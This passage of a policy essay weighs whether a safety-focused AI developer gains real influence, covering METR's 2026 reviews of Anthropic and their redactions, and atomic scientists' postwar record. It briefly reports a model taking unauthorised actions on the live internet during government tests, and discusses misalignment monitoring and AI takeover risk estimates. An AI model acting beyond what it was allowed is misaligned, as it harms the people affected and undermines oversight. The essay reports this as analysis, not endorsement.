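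Outside groups are also short of money and of time with officials. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for a strict federal law, ran out of funding in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, counted 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Most of the companies were not frontier developers, so the count shows an advantage for business in general, but it is still evidence that outsiders don't get an equal hearing.

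### What METR could see and publish

METR depends on developers more than any other outside expert does. For example, the terms of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic varied a lot from one to the next.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and read a private version with five passages withheld from the public. Two months later, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the evaluators would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if they had relied only on the evidence in its report. They agreed because of what they had learned elsewhere, some of it confidential.

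For the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

Anthropic had even more power over the October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that the company could have vetoed publication altogether. It removed nothing, though the review was quite critical. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen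 examples, missing from the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The largest review came in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and that AI caused most of the speed-up.

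METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

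This matters because the estimate is uncertain and readers would need the missing evidence to judge it. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even its own staff might reasonably disagree about it.

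METR's access let it correct the public record with information that an academic could not have found in Anthropic's public report. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it said it had plausibly passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

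### Who decides

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused a week later. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she added.

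Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. His argument is the stronger one, because MPs would not use the material to train a competitor to Claude. There is some risk of a leak, since attackers stole an access key for public models even from METR in 2026, according to its *Updates* page, but that risk justifies a secure reading room rather than withholding the material.

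Anthropic's reason is also hard to test because a company that feared an unsafe race would hide research methods that could help its rivals, and so would one that only wanted to win and make money. People at METR are best placed to say whether a particular redaction was justified, but they can't reveal what was redacted.

The newer terms are better on paper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes six researchers with company laptops and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction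 was justified. The November assessment had looser terms, under which Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, so a fair test of the new arrangement will have to wait for the next assessment.

Some critics think no terms would be good enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff have friends at the companies, it shares a building with some of their employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR has itself disclosed the friendships and the shared building, ties that would probably force an accountant to give up an audit.

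The charge of bias looks weaker after November, when METR contradicted Anthropic's public account and said publicly how much evidence was missing. The objection that METR lacks power is much stronger. METR can report that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop the model's release, and no law requires Anthropic to keep giving METR access.

### Whether they needed a careful developer

A supporter of the seat-at-the-table argument could accept all these achievements but argue that outside experts owe them to companies like Anthropic, which supplied data, jobs, funding or agreement. How far that is true depends on the group.

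The academics needed very little from the AI companies. Bengio and Hinton shared the field's highest prize in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded. The companies' agreement did help them, and ControlAI still cites it in the statement it asks lawmakers to sign, which mentions that heads of AI companies, as well as scientists, have warned of extinction. But one leading company's agreement would have been enough for that, and several had signed a warning.

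Former staff had to have worked for a developer, but it did not have to be a careful one. Kokotajlo told the Senate that he resigned partly because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). A reckless company may even produce more persuasive witnesses than a responsible one, since its employees have more to report when they leave.

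The experts' funding is harder to separate from the frontier labs. METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Some of the field's early donors also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, for example, helped found the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first big funding round. But he made his fortune from Skype and could have paid for an open letter even if Anthropic had never existed. Anthropic's own political donations came after most of the achievements described here.

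The supporter has a real point about evaluators. METR's best work in 2026 used data that only Anthropic could provide, and Anthropic was the first to promise access like an employee's. But other developers gave evaluators access too. OpenAI let METR's predecessor test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and in October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Without Anthropic, METR would probably have seen less, and later, but it would still have had some access.

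Public bodies also depend on companies' cooperation to test their models. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, so the tests created some of the risk. Still, a government body published the warning about a company's model. If companies stopped cooperating, Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test, a fallback that METR lacks.

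### What each kind of influence requires

| Kind of influence | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Promising to hold back a model | Anthropic's 2023 policy | A frontier model |
| Showing that a developer can live with a rule | Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 | A frontier model |
| Opening a company to inspection | The access METR got in 2026 | A frontier model, or a law that compels its owner |
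| Measuring how fast AI is speeding up AI research | METR's November assessment | Access |
| Testing models before release | UK AI Security Institute | Access |
| Reconstructing an incident | Painter's Senate testimony | Access, mostly to the developer's records |
| Describing life inside a company | Kokotajlo | A past job at a developer |
| Drafting a rule | EU Code of Practice; the California study | Neither |
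| Putting a danger on the agenda | The 2023 statements | Neither, though developers' agreement helps |
| Winning over legislators one by one | ControlAI | Neither, but it takes money and staff |
| Suing | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Neither |

The last row refers to a nonprofit that sued OpenAI in California the day before the Senate hearing. It wants a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the case meritless, and the court has not ruled yet.

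Drafting a rule is the most direct way to influence it, and it doesn't require a frontier model. So the seat-at-the-table argument depends on the first three rows. Those are valuable, but they mostly consist of a company agreeing to limits on itself, which wouldn't be needed if the company didn't exist.

The middle rows are becoming more important. In 2023, outsiders could learn a lot about the danger from public models. By contrast, METR, Anthropic and Byrne were worried in November 2026 about how quickly AI was improving AI inside a company, and the best evidence on that stays inside the company. Outside experts will therefore depend more on developers' consent to see the evidence, unless governments take that decision away from the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would.

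## The scientists who built the atomic bomb and postwar policy

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, gave a small group of scientists knowledge that hardly anyone else had. Many of them tried to influence how governments used the bomb and who would control it afterwards. Some advised presidents and cabinet members, while others couldn't get a petition delivered, so we can compare what scientists achieved with and without access.

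### Bohr's appeals in 1944

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, came closer than anyone to joining the project in order to influence policy. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working with the Americans. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, described Bohr's aims in a 1964 talk that Meade (2023) reproduces in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr officially came to help with the work, but his main and most secret purpose was to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before anyone had one. He expected an arms race after the war and thought the Soviets would be more willing to agree while they were still allies.

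Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. The meeting with Churchill went so badly that Bohr could hardly speak, but he left his August meeting with Roosevelt greatly encouraged. In September, the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home and initialled a secret note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, though Bohr had not proposed quite that. They also ordered enquiries to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill even suggested confining him (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021).

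The officials in charge of the project had little more say. Vannevar Bush, who headed American wartime research, learned of Roosevelt's intentions a few days later, at a meeting with Churchill's science adviser present. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), he wrote that he and his colleague James Conant were disturbed that the president had discussed postwar policy with Churchill before consulting the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, whom they had just warned about a future arms race. Bush also thought Bohr wanted Britain and America to control the bomb between them, which was nearly the opposite of Bohr's plan.

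Bohr got to see Roosevelt through his fame and his friendship with Supreme Court Justice Felix Frankfurter, and his work on the bomb had little to do with it. According to the Nuclear Secrecy blog, he had much more influence on Oppenheimer and the other Los Alamos scientists than on Roosevelt or Churchill. That influence mattered two years later.

### Advice on using the bomb

In May 1945, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the bomb and on postwar policy. Its members included Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton. Its scientific panel consisted of four leading project scientists: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, Karl's brother. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), Stimson's advisers wanted the panel partly to calm discontented scientists. A short history, *The Manhattan Project*,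 notes that the committee also heard executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, companies that had built, run or equipped the project's plants.

On 1 June, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists had already helped plan the attack. The *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) records that the military officers and scientists choosing the targets met in Oppenheimer's office.

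Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed, and within days seven of them, led by James Franck, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy or by buying up uranium, and that having more bombs than an enemy would not prevent a surprise attack. They estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the Allied nations, before using it against a city.

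They also argued that an early attack would be a mistake even if international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, they wrote, America should delay it by keeping other countries unsure whether the bomb worked.

The scientific panel came to the opposite conclusion five days later. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had "no proprietary rights" over atomic energy and no special competence in the political problems it raised. But they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used and asking how they could all cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should tell Stalin. The scientists got little more than a casual remark at the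 Potsdam conference in July, when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin and proposed nothing.

Franck took his report to Washington himself, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the museum's page on *The Franck Report* (2017). Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling surrounded by a "soundproof wall". But an assistant did summarise some of the argument for Stimson in a memo of 26 June, listed in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005).

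Leo Szilard, who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction and helped to start the American programme, tried next. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he and sixty-nine colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed public terms of surrender. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted on official channels and then held the petition until August, according to the museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it in time. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it, arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics.

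Delivering the petition would probably not have changed the decision. Stimson said he had never heard a responsible member of the government suggest leaving the bomb unused, according to a U.S. Army history. Oppenheimer, whose opposition might have carried more weight than Szilard's, supported using the bomb.

### The fight over civilian control

The scientists had much more influence on policy once they could speak in public. In October 1945, Truman backed the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had helped write. The bill would have created a powerful atomic commission that military officers could help run, and would have imposed heavy penalties on scientists who shared information.

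The scientists with the best access mostly accepted the bill. Bush and Conant testified for it, and Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Time's *Terribly More Terrible* reported that Oppenheimer supported the bill only "halfheartedly".

Younger scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, organised against it. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small Washington office and one secretary. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, found that only 6 of the 23 delegates there that November were 35 or older. Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, the standard history of the movement, summarises their message: America could not keep a monopoly on the bomb, nobody could defend against it, and an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. (Alice Kimball Smith was a sympathetic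 witness. She taught school at Los Alamos while her husband worked on the project.)

The House committee had allowed one day of hearings. After the protests it added another, and Time's *The Guilty Men* reported that it began overhauling the bill. Unions, the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters joined the campaign. Truman withdrew his support, and a Senate committee under Brien McMahon spent two months learning about atomic energy. The committee's hearings (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945) record that its scientific adviser was Edward Condon, a physicist who had briefly helped to run Los Alamos.

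McMahon's bill gave control to five civilian commissioners, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits the scientists with a major part in this. That seems right, because the president was backing a different bill when they started, and Congress made the changes they asked for. But Truman's own staff had also criticised that bill, and the scientists were allied with groups that had far more members than theirs.

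The scientists didn't get everything they wanted. The Senate added a committee to represent the armed forces, and the final law kept severe secrecy rules. Only one of the first five commissioners, Robert Bacher, had worked on the bomb.

Having built the bomb clearly helped the scientists influence policy, because newspapers and legislators wanted to hear from the people who had made it, and the scientists could explain the physics. But it helped only when they could appeal to the public. The insiders among them had access throughout, and most of them had supported the bill that lost.

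### The plan for international control

James Byrnes, the secretary of state, thought in October 1945 that it was too early for international talks. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) show him siding with Groves. By January he had changed course and appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy. To work out the details, Acheson appointed a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Oppenheimer, the panel's only nuclear physicist, taught the others the science and supplied most of the central idea.

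The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do only safer work on their own. This would make cheating easier to spot, because a national enrichment plant would itself be a violation. If countries could legally run such plants, inspectors would have to prove that a plant was secretly serving a weapons programme.

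Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added "condign punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and wanted America to destroy its bombs first. In December, the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's version 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

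The scientists greatly influenced the American draft but had no influence on the result. Baruch's changes made the plan easier to reject, though Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have rejected any version. Oppenheimer said in 1964 that nothing he knew about Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope" that even Bohr's earlier approach would have worked.

### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer's clearance

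In August 1945, Oppenheimer told the government that scientists preferred not to build a hydrogen bomb unless officials ordered them to, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eight*. The question of whether to build one became urgent after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. By then Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, the scientists and engineers who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission.

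All eight members present at its October meeting opposed a crash programme to build the weapon. Six thought America should never make one. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join in renouncing it, and called the bomb "an evil thing considered in any light". Three of the five atomic energy commissioners also advised against it.

Although the scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had exceptional access, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead on 31 January 1950, after a meeting with three senior advisers that lasted about seven minutes. The military wanted the weapon, and everyone agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build it. Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez had also worked on the first bomb, and they had lobbied for the new one, so Truman could choose which of the first bomb's makers to believe.

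Oppenheimer kept criticising the arms race. In "Atomic Weapons and American Policy", published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1953, he wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. That December, the commission suspended his security clearance. The charges cited his communist associations and also his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. Groves, who had hired Oppenheimer despite his associations, testified that he would not clear him under the current rules, and Teller testified against him.

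In June 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4–1 against restoring J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, one day before his consulting contract expired. His work on the bomb had not protected him from exclusion by the civilian commission that younger scientists had campaigned to create. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022 because of flaws in the process.

### The test ban

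In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Many scientists who had not built the bomb joined the campaign against nuclear testing that followed.

The chemist Linus Pauling turned down an invitation to lead chemistry at Los Alamos. In January 1958, he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, against nuclear testing. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control. The first, in 1957, had 22 participants.

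President Eisenhower was hearing mostly from scientists who favored more testing. In June 1957, Lawrence and Teller told him that it could produce bombs with almost no fallout. He began to hear different advice after he set up the President's Science Advisory Committee that November, following the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite. Its members included Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, but its chairman, James Killian, was a university president who had not worked on the bomb. In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect secret tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, but the pause ended in 1961.

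At a 1962 Pugwash meeting, American and Soviet scientists suggested using sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, and that December Khrushchev offered to accept three of them. The governments still disagreed about how many inspections to allow. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but not underground. The Senate approved it 80–19, although Teller testified against it.

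This was a success, but the scientists share the credit with parents worried about fallout and with two leaders whom the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened. Advisers with bomb experience helped to establish that governments could detect tests. Pauling and others without that experience made fallout a political problem. Glenn Seaborg, who had signed the Franck Report's unsuccessful warning in 1945, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission at the time (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

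Later scientists influenced policy without having built a bomb. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel (2021) describes working, mostly as an outsider, with the physicists who advised Mikhail Gorbachev on ending nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* also credits Soviet and American scientists with helping to prevent an arms race over missile defences.

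### Scoring the episodes

| Episode | Access | Influence | Was having built the bomb what counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's appeals, 1944 | High | None on the leaders, a lot on Oppenheimer | No, his fame and friends got him in |
| Scientific panel, 1945 | High | Very little; it endorsed what officials already intended | Yes, for access |
| Franck Report and Szilard's petition, 1945 | Low | None on the bomb's use | No |
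| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Low at first, then high | High | Largely, with help from large allies |
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, 1946 | High | High on the draft, none on the result | Yes |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | High | None on the decision | For access, but its makers were on both sides |
| Oppenheimer's hearing, 1954 | Removed | None | No, it did not protect him |
| Test ban, 1957–63 | High for the advisers, low for Pauling | Moderate | Partly; people who had not built it mattered too |

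Building the bomb gave the scientists access to policymakers but little control over the weapon. They never won a decision that the president and the military both saw as urgent for security. They did best on questions that were still open, such as who should run the new agency and whether a treaty was technically possible.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

The most important advantage AI developers have over the atomic scientists is that they own what they build. By August 1945 the army had its bombs and didn't need the scientists' consent to use them. The project had also continued after Rotblat left. An AI developer can keep a model off the market or set terms for its use, and a customer who wants its next model has to come back. This gives the developer more bargaining power, though customers can switch to a competitor, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Anthropic within months.

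An AI developer can also speak publicly and pay for lobbyists, whereas the scientists risked prosecution if they discussed the bomb before Hiroshima. Their one clear victory over the government came after the secrecy had partly lifted.

Other differences count against the developers. The scientists had a professional interest in free research but no product to sell, so nobody could plausibly accuse them of opposing the May-Johnson bill for profit. A chief executive who asks for rules is harder to believe. In this respect, AI companies are more like DuPont and the other contractors that the Interim Committee consulted. The committee mainly wanted to know how long the Soviets would need to build similar plants, and the contractors had no visible effect on how America used the bomb.

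The scientists also didn't have to prove that their invention was dangerous, because the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima. AI developers are warning partly about systems that don't exist yet, and they have to persuade officials before any comparable disaster has happened.

The government's monopoly on the bomb weakened the scientists' position in one way and strengthened it in another. Scientists who fell out with the government had no other customer, and Oppenheimer lost his influence over weapons policy when he lost his clearance. An AI company that falls out with the government can survive on its other business. But the scientists had only one decision-maker to convince at home, because a president could have halted the whole American programme with one order. An AI developer that stops on its own leaves its rivals free to continue.

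Franck and his colleagues wrote that they had worked so fast because they feared a German bomb. With the possible exception of Bohr, the scientists did not join the project to gain a say in policy, so their record shows how much influence builders can get, but not whether the hope of influence justifies building.

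## Weighing the influence against its price

Anyone judging the seat-at-the-table argument has to measure its benefits and costs in the same unit. A convenient one is the probability of an AI catastrophe, in percentage points:

**Net value = (added chance of better rules × what those rules are worth) − faster AI progress − silence − lost credibility**

The value of rules is the number of points of risk they remove. The last three terms are points of risk that the company adds. Another strong competitor may bring dangerous AI sooner, before anyone is ready for it. Dependence can keep a company quiet if it needs government licences, and can do the same to employees who own its shares and outside researchers who need its data or hope for a job there. Warnings are also less credible from someone with something to sell. Karpf noted that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market when Amodei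 called for a slowdown.

A positive result isn't enough, because the same people and money might have achieved more outside a lab. Most of the money wouldn't have been available for other work, since investors who want a return don't give billions to think tanks. But policy advocacy did lose people it could have used. The Center for AI Policy estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had the equivalent of about 56 full-time advocates, so another few dozen capable people could have made a large difference.

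The sum covers policy only. A defender can add the value of safety research and useful products, but has to estimate those separately.

### What better rules could be worth

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has estimated the risk of an AI takeover at different levels of political will. His Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. He first put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which reduced the difference between the two plans from 38 percentage points to 26.

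In Plan A of *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that Greenblatt worked on, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. Plan C relies much more on a company. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes it as a scenario where a responsible developer leads and is willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of a takeover. Anthropic would presumably like to be that developer.

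These estimates are one researcher's judgement, and his own revision changed the estimated gain by 12 points. If someone thinks the risk of takeover is 2% today, no plan can reduce it by more than 2 points. The 26-point gain would also come from a US–China agreement, which no company can sign. But if a developer raised the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point, that would reduce the risk by about a quarter of a point, which is a huge benefit by ordinary standards.

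However, if the danger is as great as Greenblatt thinks, losing a month of preparation is also very harmful. Higher stakes increase both the benefit of the developer's influence and the harm from the lost time, so they don't show which is greater.

### The sum with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up. Both people think good rules would remove 10 points of risk, well under half of Greenblatt's later gain.

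| Input | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of better rules | 12% | 10% |
| What the rules are worth | 10 points | 10 points |
| **Benefit** | **1.2** | **1.0** |
| How much sooner dangerous AI arrives | 2 months | 6 months |
| Risk added by each lost month | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Cost of faster progress** | **0.2** | **1.2** |
| Cost of silence | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Cost of lost credibility | 0.1 | 0.15 |
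| **Net value of the seat** | **+0.8** | **−0.5** |
| Value of the same people working outside a lab | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Advantage over working outside** | **+0.5** | **−0.9** |

The harm from faster progress is the only input that changes the sign of either result when the defender and the critic swap values for it. With the critic's value of 1.2, the defender's result falls from +0.5 to −0.5. With the defender's value of 0.2, the critic's result rises from −0.9 to +0.1.

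That is partly because the two columns are deliberately similar on everything else. But people do disagree most about acceleration, and it is the hardest input to measure because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

The defender's case also fails if it overestimates influence by too much. With the rest of that column unchanged, the advantage disappears if the added chance of better rules is only 7%. Endorsing a bill that already has the votes adds little to that chance.

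### Founding a company and staying at the frontier

Anthropic's founders could have chosen in 2021 not to create another competitor. Judging their decision means weighing all the acceleration the company ever causes against everything it ever achieves in policy. Founding the company was controversial even among people who shared their worries. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four helpful kinds of work, alongside alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. It acknowledges that many readers assume such projects do more harm than good. One fear is that every company will consider itself careful.

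The value of another safety-minded developer's policy influence also depends on how many such developers already have influence. Suppose each has an independent 30% chance of supplying the support that a good law needs. The first adds 30 percentage points to the law's chances. The second adds 21, because it matters only in the 70% of cases where the first fails, and the third adds about 15. The harm from accelerating AI development need not shrink in the same way, and may grow if another competitor makes everyone hurry.

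A developer that talks about safety may not use its policy influence to promote it. OpenAI's 2018 charter argued for working at the cutting edge, but in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047. Anthropic's qualified support for the bill therefore mattered more in 2024 than it would have in September 2026, when OpenAI was also asking Congress for binding rules. A founder today would be adding a voice for regulation when two leading developers already ask for it.

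The decision to stay at the frontier differs from the decision to enter because Anthropic can't undo the acceleration it has already caused. If it stopped training stronger models now, its customers and many of its researchers would probably go to its rivals, so quitting would prevent only part of the future acceleration. It would also soon lose whatever influence depends on having a frontier model. But Anthropic is now a leader, so each further year at the front may speed up the field more than its early years did. Someone could consistently think that the founders made a mistake but the company should now stay, or that it did little harm as a small follower but should now stop.

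A company that considers only whether to continue could end up never stopping. Before every new model, its past work can't be undone and one more step looks small, so it could find the case for continuing persuasive each time. A firm stopping condition would guard against this, but Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but outsiders can't easily tell how much evidence would change his mind.

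### Leicht's three conflicting roles

In late 2025, Leicht argued that a frontier developer can't be a neutral authority on AI, an advocate for particular policies and a political dissenter all at once. A neutral authority publishes facts that all sides trust. But if a company wants a law, opponents who doubt the danger will discount any frightening evidence it releases. Leicht thought this would tempt the company to publish something even more alarming, which opponents would discount too. Keeping its distance from the president gives people a partisan reason to disbelieve the company and makes it harder to get anything passed.

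He advised Anthropic to cut back on politics and protect its authority, because other people could lobby but few could report what happens inside a frontier lab. He also doubted that Anthropic would have much influence on policy in future, writing that in a polarised Congress the audience for a "slightly more thoughtful tech company" might be five Senate Democrats.

Anthropic did the opposite of what he advised, and much of what he feared then happened. He had guessed that it might give money to Public First, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million. He had noted that the company had not yet lost contracts over its political distance. The Pentagon blacklisted it that month, though over contract terms rather than campaign money, and in June the Commerce Department's order took its newest models offline. There were also signs that ministers were discounting its warnings. One campaigner who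 briefed government ministers after the Mythos announcement found many of them suspicious of Anthropic and wondering whether the danger was hype.

Other events fit Leicht's argument less well. The administration took Mythos seriously even while it was fighting Anthropic in court, probably because other people could check the software flaws the model had found. Evidence that others can check depends less on the reputation of whoever presents it. METR has also shown that an outside group can be the authority if a developer gives it access. Anthropic now campaigns while outsiders assess its evidence, which is roughly the reverse of the division of work Leicht wanted.

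Dissent may also benefit Anthropic. Leicht recognised that distance from Trump could help if the public turned against AI and the tech companies allied with him. Nobody knows yet whether the incoming Democratic Congress will do more for the company than listen to it.

Leicht has since described a danger that affects every developer. He wrote in *Locked Down* in August 2026 that officials were taking control of model releases without clear laws, and that developers went along because they feared something worse. Officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos, and OpenAI held back a series of models when the government told it to. A developer in this position talks to officials constantly but has more to lose by contradicting them. Anthropic's stand on chip sales shows that its dependence on officials has not kept it silent on every issue.

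### Asking to slow down

If policy influence is worth having, a company that has it should be willing to use it for the requests that matter most. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, Axios reported. Anthropic joined them. The petition, Pacing the Frontier, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Reece (2026) quotes a passage saying that society "may need the option to buy time".

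Critics suspected hype or regulatory capture. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answered that he agreed with what he signed and that every signatory he knew was sincere. That is a good answer to accusations of bad faith, but sincere people can be wrong about whether pacing would work.

OpenAI responded to the petition by saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition is decent evidence that working at a frontier lab gives people standing to make such a request. It is weaker evidence for the value of having a careful lab, since employees of several competing companies signed it.

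Amodei went further in September, writing that the industry must slow down. Karpf reported that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. But Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

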